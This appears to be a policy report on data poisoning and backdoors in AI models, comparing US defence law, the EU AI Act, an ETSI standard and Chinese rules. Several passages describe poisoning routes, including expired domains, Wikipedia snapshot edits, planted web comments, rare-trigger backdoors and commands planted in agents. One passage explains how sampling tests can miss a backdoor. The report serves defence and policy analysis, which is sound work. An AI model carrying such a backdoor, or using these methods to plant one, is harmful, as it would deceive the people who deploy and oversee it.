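Both sides cite a survey by Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*. The researchers, all from Microsoft, interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations. One security analyst said the main threats were targeted phishing emails and malware, and that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic". Only six organisations were ready to assign staff to the problem. Yet when the researchers asked which attack would affect them most, ten organisations chose poisoning, more than any other attack.

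NSCAI used the survey to show how unprepared organisations were, reporting that only three of the 28 had the right tools. Of the other 25, 22 said they lacked the tools and three, all government organisations, gave no satisfactory answer. The survey is therefore least informative about government organisations, which mattered most to the Commission. It also left out start-ups and covered mainly the United States and Europe. Its questions covered preparation and fears, not attacks suffered, so it can't show how often attackers poison training data.

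In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue from three case studies and other real-world evidence that attackers use simple tactics against systems that rely on machine learning, and that security staff have therefore given the elaborate attacks in research papers a low priority. The gradients in the title are calculations of how a small change to an input would alter a model's output. Researchers use them to design attacks, but real attackers apparently seldom do. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites the work on the lack of concrete evidence that any real attacker has used gradients to evade an intrusion detector.

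This is a good reason to doubt that criminals will craft feature collisions, but a much weaker reason to doubt that they will poison web data. Posting comments and buying expired domains are simple tactics, and Souly and colleagues' poison required no gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues' call for threat models based on cost is useful to both sides. An analyst who claims that a state would poison a model should compare the cost and likely result with those of phishing one of the developer's employees.

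R Street's *Safeguarding AI*, a primer for policymakers, suggests a different reason for calm, which is that large models trained on varied data may be less prone to poisoning than models trained on small, specialised datasets. This may be true of general damage, but the experiments with rare triggers suggest it isn't true of backdoors.

### Who benefits from a security framing

Another objection is that minimum standards could strengthen the large developers whose security they are meant to improve. These companies can afford auditors, background checks and detailed provenance records more easily than a university or a volunteer project that publishes an open dataset. Permission to coordinate on security could also help them make agreements that competition law should prevent. Mahmood limits his minimum standards to large developers, which answers part of this objection, and Hershkovitz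 warns against placing prohibitive burdens on innovation. Neither estimates what the rules would cost a small developer.

Secrecy is a further risk, because a company or ministry can cite national security to withhold training data that outside researchers need to check for poison. Some secrecy is reasonable, because an attacker who knows exactly how a filter works can design poison to evade it. Governments could give independent auditors confidential access to the data. Mahmood also recognises that companies may hide their weaknesses. He proposes protecting whistleblowers and reports that some security staff feel discouraged from speaking publicly.

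A loose definition of poisoning could make both problems worse. FDD says an AI bill of materials would help agencies avoid software trained on data shaped by Chinese censorship and propaganda. Agencies may have good reasons to avoid such software, but a developer who collects biased text hasn't necessarily been attacked. Hershkovitz compares poisoning to ideological editing on Wikipedia and to attempts to manipulate search rankings. If governments count all of this as poisoning, the threat will seem better documented than it is, and officials could treat unwelcome opinions as hostile acts.

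### Evidence that would change minds

A confirmed case of a state planting a backdoor in a deployed model would do most to persuade sceptics, particularly if investigators could show what the state gained and why it hadn't used an easier method. Independent confirmation of the DeepSeek claim would also help, although a lone researcher getting round a chatbot's safeguards is very different from wartime sabotage. An experiment with a few hundred poisoned documents, on a model close to the size of today's largest and with full post-training, would show whether so few documents can still produce a harmful behaviour.

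It is harder to say what should reassure the advocates, because a model with a dormant backdoor looks like a clean one. Finding no attacks would be more reassuring if investigators had access to developers' training data and had shown that they could find test poison hidden there. With a developer's consent, a red team could also place harmless test documents on the open web, record how many got through curation, and check whether the finished model had learned the planted behaviour. The claim that states can cheaply poison models through the web would be much weaker if large, well-designed attempts repeatedly failed, but if even a small attempt succeeded, sceptics could no longer dismiss the attack as impractical. Mahmood wants US security agencies to run exercises with developers that cover data collection and filtering, and those exercises could include this test.

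## United States defence law and guidance on poisoned data

Congress legislated on poisoned data, without waiting for a confirmed attack, in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, the annual law that sets US defence policy. The House passed it by 312 votes to 112 and the Senate by 77 to 20, and President Trump signed it on 18 December 2025, according to *FY2026 NDAA*, a summary by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's own research staff. Three of the act's sections deal with the security of AI systems, and one of them specifically mentions data poisoning.

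### What the three sections require

Section 1512 gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days to "develop and implement a Department of Defense-wide policy" on AI security, according to the text in AGORA, a public archive of AI laws (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, 2025). The policy must address a list of threats that includes prompt injection, supply chain attacks and model serialization attacks, which hide malicious code in the file that stores a model. Data poisoning is not on the list, although it could count as a supply chain attack. The policy must set standards for protecting systems against "corruption and unauthorized manipulation". The secretary also had to review the department's existing practices, and report to Congress by 31 August 2026.

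The term "data poisoning" appears in section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026, which concerns what the Pentagon buys, although the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) says that section 1512 covers it. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the defence secretary must develop a framework of security standards that covers supply chain risks, "including counterfeit parts or data poisoning risks", as well as adversarial tampering, insiders, theft and incident reporting. The framework applies to every part of an AI system the department acquires, including the model's weights and the data used to develop it. The strictest requirements are for the most capable systems, which should get protection similar to that of national security systems.

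Section 6601 concerns the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025) records that the NSA's director must write guidance on protecting AI from "theft or sabotage by nation-state adversaries". The director must also identify where in the supply chain an adversary could compromise a system's integrity, which would include the training data. The sentence that creates the duty mentions only theft, and sabotage first appears in the list of what the guidance must contain.

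| Section | Who must act | What they must produce | Deadline | Effect on contractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1512 | Secretary of Defense | Security policy | 16 June 2026 | None directly |
| 1512 | Secretary of Defense | Report to Congress | 31 August 2026 | None |
| 1513 | Secretary of Defense | Security framework and contract rules | None | Binding once in their contracts |
| 1513 | Secretary of Defense | Progress update to Congress | 16 June 2026 | None |
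| 6601 | NSA director | Security guidance, which may be classified | None | Voluntary |

### From statute to contract

Section 1513 directs the secretary to amend the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement, the Pentagon's purchasing rules, "or take other similar action" to require contractors to follow the framework. The requirement covers any organisation with a Pentagon agreement to develop, deploy, store or host a covered AI system. The law firm Crowell & Moring predicts in *CMMC for AI?* (2026) that the Pentagon's buying power could turn these requirements into standards for the wider market.

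The definition leaves out many people who can poison data. A labelling company that works only for the developer has no agreement with the Pentagon, so the section doesn't cover it directly. The Pentagon could require developers to pass the rules on to their suppliers, as defence contracts often require, but a contract can't bind a stranger who edits Wikipedia or comments on a blog.

The framework should also build on existing programmes where feasible, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which assesses whether contractors adequately protect sensitive government information. Crowell & Moring note that CMMC began with the defence act for fiscal year 2020 and was not final until autumn 2025. At that pace, enforceable AI rules would arrive in about 2031. According to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, the Pentagon has since suspended CMMC's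 second phase, due to start in November 2026, to look for ways to reduce the burden on contractors. The suspension doesn't repeal section 1513, but it leaves the new framework tied to a programme under review.

CMMC is also a poor starting point for dealing with data poisoning, because its purpose is to stop sensitive information from getting out. A developer could encrypt its network, vet its staff and lock up its model's weights, and still train on a poisoned web page that its own crawler collected. To deal with poisoning, the framework will have to add controls on incoming data.

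Section 1513 requires the secretary to weigh the security benefits of the rules against how much they would slow AI development, and the result will partly determine how strict the rules are. *The NDAA*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), contrasts this requirement with a strategy memo that Secretary Pete Hegseth issued in January 2026. In the memo, Hegseth declares that "speed wins" and accepts "the risks of imperfect alignment" as smaller than the risks of moving too slowly. He also sets a 30-day target for adopting new models. *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a paper by Courtney, a naval officer, discusses this target alongside the act's binding security requirements.

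### Deadlines that outsiders can't check

The department-wide policy under section 1512 and the progress update under section 1513 were both due on 16 June 2026. In July, the Washington Examiner's *Binders won’t stop bullets* noted that the date for the update had passed. In August, the Examiner described the section 1512 report as still to come.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether the Pentagon met these deadlines, because the update and the report go to congressional committees and the act doesn't require anyone to publish them or the policy. The framework itself has no deadline. Basumallik and colleagues still treated it as unfinished in July and advised outside experts to look for chances to comment. The clearest public sign of progress would be a contract rule, since contractors must be able to read a rule to follow it.

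Section 1533, a separate requirement with later deadlines, gives a Pentagon team until June 2027 to develop a standard way of assessing AI models, and the department until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. Basumallik and colleagues observe that some of the most consequential systems may have far fewer users. For example, a model that helps forty analysts choose targets might never get this assessment.

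### The June 2026 memorandum

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security. According to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026), it aims to speed up AI adoption and improve protection against foreign theft and manipulation. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) mentions neither data poisoning nor the 2026 act, but some of its orders could affect both.

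The memorandum's most relevant order gives defence and intelligence leaders until 3 October 2026 (120 days) to write a strategy that sets "baseline AI security practices". The memorandum's definition of AI security includes "data pipelines and labeling systems", so these practices could cover poisoned web data and dishonest raters. The same deadline applies to standard methods for testing AI systems. White House officials review both the strategy and the methods before publication, so the public versions could appear much later, and classified material could be left out entirely.

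Another order requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can "materially modify" an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. This would forbid a supplier from secretly altering a model's weights after delivery, but it is less useful against poisoned data. Poison in the pretraining data has already affected the model before delivery. If a later update introduces new poison, the government may approve the update without knowing about the poison.

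The memorandum also orders agencies to set up shared exchanges for data and models. A poisoned dataset in such an exchange could reach several agencies at once, but they would also have one place to withdraw it from. In a second client note, *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the memorandum's principles to become contract requirements. Agency heads must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but can grant exceptions of up to a year.

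### What the next act may add

The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a subcommittee draft from May 2026, would create a central Pentagon programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The programme could provide a record of incidents, which the debate over poisoning lacks. A backdoor would fit the draft's definition of a vulnerability, which includes any exploitable weakness that could cause "unauthorized or unintended behavior". Contractors and subcontractors could report problems in good faith without losing work for doing so. If a problem affected the whole department, officials would have to confirm that any planned fix was in place before the system could remain in use.

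The programme would be most useful if many offices used the same poisoned model, because they could all be warned after one discovery. It would be less useful for counting attacks, because an investigator would first have to recognise that poisoned data caused a failure.

The same draft would write into law the target of putting new models on the Pentagon's shared AI platforms within 30 days of their public release. The process would include adversarial testing, supply chain assessments and a record of each model's versions, and it would be consistent with the policy and framework that sections 1512 and 1513 of the 2026 act require. If those documents are late or vague, the department could have a deadline for adopting models before it has clear standards for checking their data.

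None of this was law by the end of November 2026. The House passed its bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. A vote to begin debate on the Senate's version had failed eight days earlier, according to the legislation tracker Legis1. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) listed the act among the tasks facing Congress after the November elections. Huber (2026) described the final text as still under negotiation in a newspaper column of 28 November, *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who’s Checking the Strategy?* The reporting programme has a fair chance of surviving in some form, because Basumallik and colleagues found provisions on the subject in both chambers' versions.

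### Guidance beneath the law

While the binding rules are pending, the most specific official advice on poisoned data is voluntary. In May 2025, the NSA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published an information sheet on AI data security. It recommends ten practices, most of them familiar from ordinary computer security. They include using reliable sources, recording provenance, checking hashes, signing every authorised change to a dataset, restricting access and encrypting stored data.

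The sheet also covers web-scale poisoning and adopts much of what Carlini and colleagues proposed. It recommends published hashes to counter split-view poisoning, and a random copying order or a review period for Wikipedia's snapshots.

The sheet's advice on crawled pages is weaker because no trusted original exists. It suggests relying on agreement between sources, for example by trusting a picture and caption only if the pair appears on many websites. This would stop an attacker who controls one site, but it might help an attacker who posts the same claim in thousands of comments, or a network like Pravda that publishes each story on dozens of sites.

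The 2025 edition of the US standards institute's attack taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, provides a common vocabulary. It classifies attacks by the stage of learning at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. For generative models, it places data poisoning under supply chain attacks. If the Pentagon adopts that classification, the policy under section 1512 has to cover poisoning even though the section doesn't mention it. The taxonomy also describes defences and their limits, but it doesn't specify which defences are enough for a contractor.

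The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 names data poisoning as a threat to the performance of AI systems. It directs several agencies to refine the Pentagon's frameworks for responsible AI and write an intelligence community standard on AI assurance, according to *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025), a review by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. The plan sets the administration's priorities but imposes no duties on developers.

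### Which measures would stop which attacks

The experiments described earlier give a rough test of these measures, assuming that a contractor carries them out competently.

| Attack | Most relevant measure | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| New pictures on an expired domain | Checking published hashes | Stops the substitution, but also rejects many harmless pictures |
| An edit just before a Wikipedia snapshot | Signing and hashing the snapshot | None, because the edit is already in the signed file |
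| Comments on crawled web pages | Recording each page's source | Helps with removal once somebody finds the poison |
| An employee altering stored ratings | Access controls and signed changes | Prevents or exposes most alterations |
| A contractor submitting dishonest ratings | Recording who supplied each rating | Allows removal once somebody notices |
| A dataset written by a compromised model | Using reliable sources | Works only if the developer already distrusts the source |
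| A command planted in an agent during pretraining | Limiting what the agent may run | Blocks the command but leaves the backdoor in place |

The measures work best against people who need access to a developer's systems, such as employees and intruders. They do much less to stop strangers from planting text on the public web, although the case for government action rests largely on that threat. The mismatch is understandable, because an agency can inspect a contractor's access controls in a day but has no comparable way to check billions of web pages for planted text.

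The measure against the planted command isn't specific to poisoning, and the data security sheet mainly covers data rather than what agents may do. The framework under section 1513 could fill this gap because it must cover adversarial tampering and continuous monitoring as well as training data.

Section 1532 of the act also prohibits the Pentagon from using AI from DeepSeek and from companies in countries including China and Russia, with case-by-case waivers. This reduces the risk of a hostile developer building in a backdoor, but it doesn't protect against hostile text on the web, which American developers also collect.

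### What a buyer can check

An agency that buys a commercial model usually doesn't see the training data. It can check a digital signature to confirm that the model it received is the one the developer released. This detects tampering after release, but a model trained on poisoned data passes the same check.

The data security sheet advises buyers to ask developers to certify that their training data contained no known compromised material. An honest developer could sign this certificate for a poisoned model if it did not know about the poison, but the certificate still gives developers a reason to look for poison and keep records. To check the records, the agency would need an auditor with access to the data or a cryptographic proof of what the developer trained on, though neither would show that the recorded data was clean.

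An agency could also scan the model, but IARPA's TrojAI programme found traditional detectors obsolete for large language models, and Microsoft's newer scanner requires the weights, which the developer of a hosted model normally keeps. The agency could require the developer to run a scanner or to give an independent assessor access to the weights, but it would then be relying on a tool that has found simple backdoors in fairly small models.

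Any agency can test how a model behaves. Apollo Research recommend that the Pentagon compare test results with failure rates it has decided in advance to accept. This works for faults that appear in ordinary use, but a backdoor can easily pass. Let q be the share of test requests that contain the trigger, s the share of those on which the backdoor works, and n the number of requests. The chance of seeing the bad behaviour at least once is

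> 1 − (1 − qs)ⁿ

In a hypothetical example, one request in 10,000 contains the trigger, and the backdoor works half the time. A test of 10,000 requests would have about a 39% chance of revealing the backdoor, and raising that chance to 95% would take about 60,000 requests. Even if the tester saw the behaviour, the model would pass if the agency accepted failures on 0.1% of requests, because the average failure rate is only 0.005%. Testers therefore need to investigate individual failures that could do serious harm, however rare they are. Running more requests won't reveal the backdoor if its trigger is a secret string that never appears in the tests.

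An agency has an advantage over the developer because it knows its own names, file paths and equipment. In Hu and colleagues' largest model, file paths containing a company's name set off the backdoor in about half of attempts. If that company had tried ten different setup requests with its own paths, it would have had about a 99.9% chance of seeing the command at least once. The tests would have to run in an isolated environment, and someone would have to notice that the download address was wrong. Section 1534 of the act already orders a Pentagon task force to develop such environments, though mainly for training staff and experimenting with AI.

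The developer may also discover poison after the sale. A contract could require the developer to keep hashes of every dataset, report any poison it finds and identify which versions of the model were trained on the poisoned data. The agency would then need an earlier version to use, or a way to work without the model, while the developer retrains it.

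## Rules on poisoned data in the European Union, the United Kingdom and China

The US defence act works mainly through Pentagon purchasing, so it does little about poisoned civilian models, such as one that screens job applicants or recommends a medicine. The European Union, the United Kingdom and China have all issued rules or standards for civilian AI that mention data poisoning by name.

### The EU's product safety law

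The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI mainly according to how risky its use is. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to withstand outsiders' attempts to change how they behave. High-risk systems include those that select job applicants, assess creditworthiness, help run critical infrastructure, or act as safety components in products such as medical devices. The duty falls mainly on the provider, the company that puts a system on the EU market under its own name, wherever it is based.

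The official text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires a provider's technical measures to include, "where appropriate", ways to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data or pretrained components. A company that builds a credit model on a downloaded language model therefore has to consider backdoors in the download as well as poisoning of its own data. The article doesn't specify a method. Because no scanner finds backdoors reliably, a regulator could ask how the provider checked its sources but could hardly demand proof that the model has no backdoor.

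Some of the wording may weaken the protection. Providers must declare their systems' accuracy, but a backdoor barely changes accuracy on ordinary inputs. The general duty concerns attacks by "unauthorised third parties". An employee isn't a third party, and a contractor who submits dishonest ratings is authorised to submit them. The sentence about poisoning has no such limit, so it may cover attacks by both, but a provider could dispute this.

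Article 10 requires providers to account for how they collected their data and where it came from, and the data must be relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible. Records of origin would help in removing poisoned data, but the rule on errors would not exclude carefully made poison such as Shafahi and colleagues' correctly labelled dog pictures.

Providers don't have to meet these duties yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

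The act's separate rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Under Article 55, developers of the most capable models must test them against attacks, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models and their physical infrastructure. The article doesn't mention data poisoning, though a backdoor in a widely used model could count as a systemic risk. Protecting a model from intruders doesn't stop it from learning from a poisoned web page. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025), a legal analysis, identifies shortcomings in both Article 15 and Article 55.

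A model normally falls into this top category if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Training the largest model in Souly and colleagues' 250-document experiment took about 2 × 10²² calculations, a five-hundredth of that threshold, by the usual estimate of six calculations per parameter per token. Developers who must assess the risk of poisoning in top-category models therefore have little direct evidence from models that large.

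The act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so most of the satellite and battlefield scenarios in the national security argument fall outside it. An army that uses the same commercial chatbot as everyone else benefits from whatever the developer does to comply, but the act does not cover a version built only for the army.

### A British code and a European standard

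The British government published a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI in January 2025. ETSI, a European standards organisation, based a technical specification on it, according to Cadzow's slides on ETSI's work. In December 2025, ETSI turned the specification into a European standard, EN 304 223. The industry association techUK says in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* that the standard also builds on earlier guidelines from the British and American cyber security agencies.

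ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) treats poisoning as one of many risks that a security team has to manage. It has 13 principles, which cover staff training, access control, updates and the disposal of old models, among other things. Its main provisions on poisoned data are:

- Developers and operators must analyse threats to their systems, and should include data poisoning in the analysis.
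- Developers, operators and those who control the data must check and clean it when they design a model. They must repeat this when they revise the model in response to user feedback or continuous learning.
- Developers who use public data must document where it came from, how they obtained it and how they used it. They should record at least the source, such as a page's web address, and the time of collection.
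- Operators should examine their logs for unexpected behaviour, which poisoning might have caused.

ETSI expects the discovery of poisoned data "to occur after training (if at all)", so the third provision is meant to let developers tell whether a reported attack reached their datasets. The time of collection matters as much as the address, because the address alone does not show whether data was downloaded before or after an attack. If an attacker bought an expired domain in June, pictures downloaded from it in May are the originals, but those downloaded in July may be poisoned.

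ETSI also recommends that operators be able to restore a "known good state" after an attack. This works well if the poison came from a recent batch of user feedback, but poison from pretraining may be in every version of the model.

Under another provision, developers and operators must give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems. This would limit the damage from an undetected backdoor. Hu and colleagues recommended a similar control for their poisoned agents.

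Although these provisions use the word "must", they bind only those who choose to follow the standard. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards, but companies don't have to comply. The entry in Estonia's standards catalogue, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no related EU directive or regulation, so a provider can't assume that following the standard will satisfy Article 15 of the AI Act. Customers could still make the standard binding by writing it into contracts. ETSI has published a companion document on how to assess compliance.

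### China's security ministry and its figures

China's most prominent warnings have come from the Ministry of State Security, its main civilian intelligence agency. On 5 August 2025, the ministry warned on WeChat that polluted training data threatened national security (Zou, 2025, *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says*). The ministry also described "recursive pollution", in which false text written by one model becomes training data for the next.

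The ministry cited research showing that harmful output could increase by 11.2% if 0.01% of the training text is false. Zou's article doesn't identify the research, but it was probably Alber and colleagues' experiment with medical falsehoods. If so, the figure measures harmful medical statements and is weak evidence about political rumours or market manipulation. It is also unclear whether the increase is relative or in percentage points. If a clean model gave harmful answers 10% of the time, the rate would rise to about 11.1% in the first case and 21.2% in the second.

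China's Ministry of State Security issued a second warning in April 2026, according to *Mainland State Security Ministry Wary of "AI Poisoning"* in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. The ministry described false web content, backdoors planted through fine-tuning or tampering, and a growing commercial trade in both. It told AI operators to check their sources strictly and keep data traceable, which are sensible measures against poisoning. But the first harm it listed was to political and ideological security. It warned that hostile foreign forces could use chatbots to spread rumours and smear the Communist Party and the government.

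### Where poison and politics overlap

China's detailed requirements are in a national standard, *Security Specification for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-training and Fine-tuning Data* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard recommends but does not require that developers detect poisoned data and then repair or remove it, and assessors may skip this recommendation. It applies both to data that degrades a model in general and to data with particular features that cause particular errors.

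The rules on "illegal and harmful information" are stricter. Developers must not use a source if such information makes up more than 5% of it, and they must filter all their training data to remove it. The term covers 29 risks listed in a companion standard. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in *Cybersecurity Technology*, its translation of an earlier draft, that "safety" there included censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

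The tests for this material would be a poor way to find a backdoor. Assessors take at least 4,000 random items from the training data, and at least 96% must be free of the listed risks. If the clean documents in Souly and colleagues' largest dataset were about as long as the 250 poisoned ones, a sample of 4,000 would have about a 0.6% chance of containing a poisoned document. A second test runs keyword filters and classifiers on at least a tenth of the data. A tenth would contain about 25 of the poisoned documents, but a filter for political or obscene text is unlikely to flag their random characters.

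Some of the other requirements would help against poisoning. Developers must record the web address of each page they collect and, for text written by another model, that model's name and version. Those who train on foreign data must include a reasonable proportion of Chinese data, which might dilute a foreign propaganda campaign but probably wouldn't remove a backdoor with a rare trigger. Each source must also supply at least 1% of the data of its type. Taken literally, this allows at most 100 sources per type, which would rule out an ordinary web crawl unless the whole crawl counts as one source.

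The data standard is formally only recommended, but companies have a reason to follow it. According to CSET's translation of the final companion standard, officials can use the companion standard when registering AI services that could influence public opinion, and it may be used together with the data standard. In a note on the companion standard, CSET questions how enforceable its stricter measures are, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they release new models.

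Chinese commentators also apply the terms poisoning and pollution to political content. Zou quotes a cyber security professor, Zhang Xi, who warns of malicious poisoning and gives separatist statements about Tibet by foreign models as an example. *Spear and Shield in the Battle over Data* (Zhang and Wang, 2026), published in the newspaper China Youth Daily, describes ideological errors as a "more sensitive" path of pollution. A data worker told the newspaper that foreign models gave ambiguous answers on ethnic questions, and that his team scores training data for values as well as factual accuracy.

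The ministry's concern has some basis, because states flood the web with political text, as the Pravda network has done. But a developer who deletes accurate reports about Tibet censors the data and leaves it just as vulnerable to poisoning.

### The wristband that didn't exist

In 2026, Chinese authorities and state media turned their attention to firms that sell generative engine optimisation (GEO), the practice of writing web content so that chatbots will cite it. On 15 March, the state broadcaster's annual consumer rights programme showed how easily this could be abused. In a test described by Chen (2026) in *315 Gala Exposes Grey Industry of AI "Poisoning"*, an industry insider made up a smart wristband called Apollo-9, and a GEO program wrote promotional articles about it and posted two of them. Two hours later, a chatbot described the wristband's "quantum entanglement" sensor as though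 it were real. After the program posted 11 more articles over three days, two chatbots recommended the product.

The short delay suggests web search rather than training, as with the journalist's hot-dog prank. *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Alibaba made a similar distinction in their replies. ByteDance said such systems hadn't affected its chatbot, and Alibaba said they didn't affect its model's core reasoning. Chinese officials and newspapers nevertheless call the practice poisoning. *Governing "AI Pollution" Requires Both Prevention and Control* (People's Daily, 2026) defines poisoning as putting malicious data into training data, and reports that China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, has made it a priority target of an enforcement campaign.

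The first reported fines were small and were imposed under ordinary commercial law. IThome's *Planting Advertisements in AI as "False Advertising"* describes two GEO firms, each fined 50,000 yuan (about $7,000). The Shenzhen firm had probed chatbots to learn what they tended to cite, then posted invented industry ratings on social media. The Beijing firm had published made-up figures about itself on its website, including a 49% market share.

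*Clarifying the Boundary between GEO "Optimisation" and "Poisoning"* (Chen and Zhu, 2026) explains why regulators find false advertising easier to prove than interference with an AI service. For false advertising, they only have to show that a firm published misleading claims to promote a business, even if no chatbot repeated them. To prove interference, they would need evidence of what the firm did and how it affected the service, and a single chatbot answer isn't enough. Chen and Zhu suggest repeated tests at different times and records of when and where the firm posted its content. They stress that promoting true information through GEO is legal. *On the Economic Law Regulation of Generative Engine Optimization* (Ge, 2026) likewise argues that regulators can apply existing advertising and competition law.

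### Product safety, cyber security and state security

The table compares the three main texts. "Required" means required of anyone the text applies to, or who claims to follow it.

| | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | ETSI standard | Chinese data standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Voluntary | Recommended |
| Measures against poisoned data | Required "where appropriate" | Data checks required | Recommended |
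| Record of where data came from | Required | Required for public data | Required, including web addresses |
| Limit on political content | None | None | Part of a 5% limit on illegal and harmful information |

The EU's AI Act treats poisoning as a matter of product safety, so the duty to guard against it depends on what a system is for. The duty would cover a poisoned hiring tool, but might not cover a general coding agent with the same backdoor unless the agent's model is among the most capable. The act regulates companies that supply or use AI, and places no duty on an outsider who poisons the data.

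The British approach suits any organisation that already has a security team, and covers both coding agents and hiring tools. It also includes the control on permissions, which works even when nobody has found the poison. But the code is voluntary, and the developers least interested in security are the least likely to adopt it.

Of the three, only China's authorities have reportedly fined firms for what they call poisoning. The firms were domestic marketing companies that published false claims under their own names, and it would be hard to fine a foreign intelligence service or an anonymous attacker. China's rules also focus on forbidden content, so they can miss documents that plant a backdoor but are politically harmless and factually correct.

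None of the three sets of rules puts a firm duty on the makers of public datasets, although Carlini and colleagues found that these makers could publish hashes of the original pictures to stop attackers from substituting others. The ETSI standard comes closest because its category of "data custodians" could include these makers, but it is voluntary. The AI Act and the Chinese standard mainly make the company that uses a dataset responsible for checking it, even when only the dataset's maker saw the original pictures.
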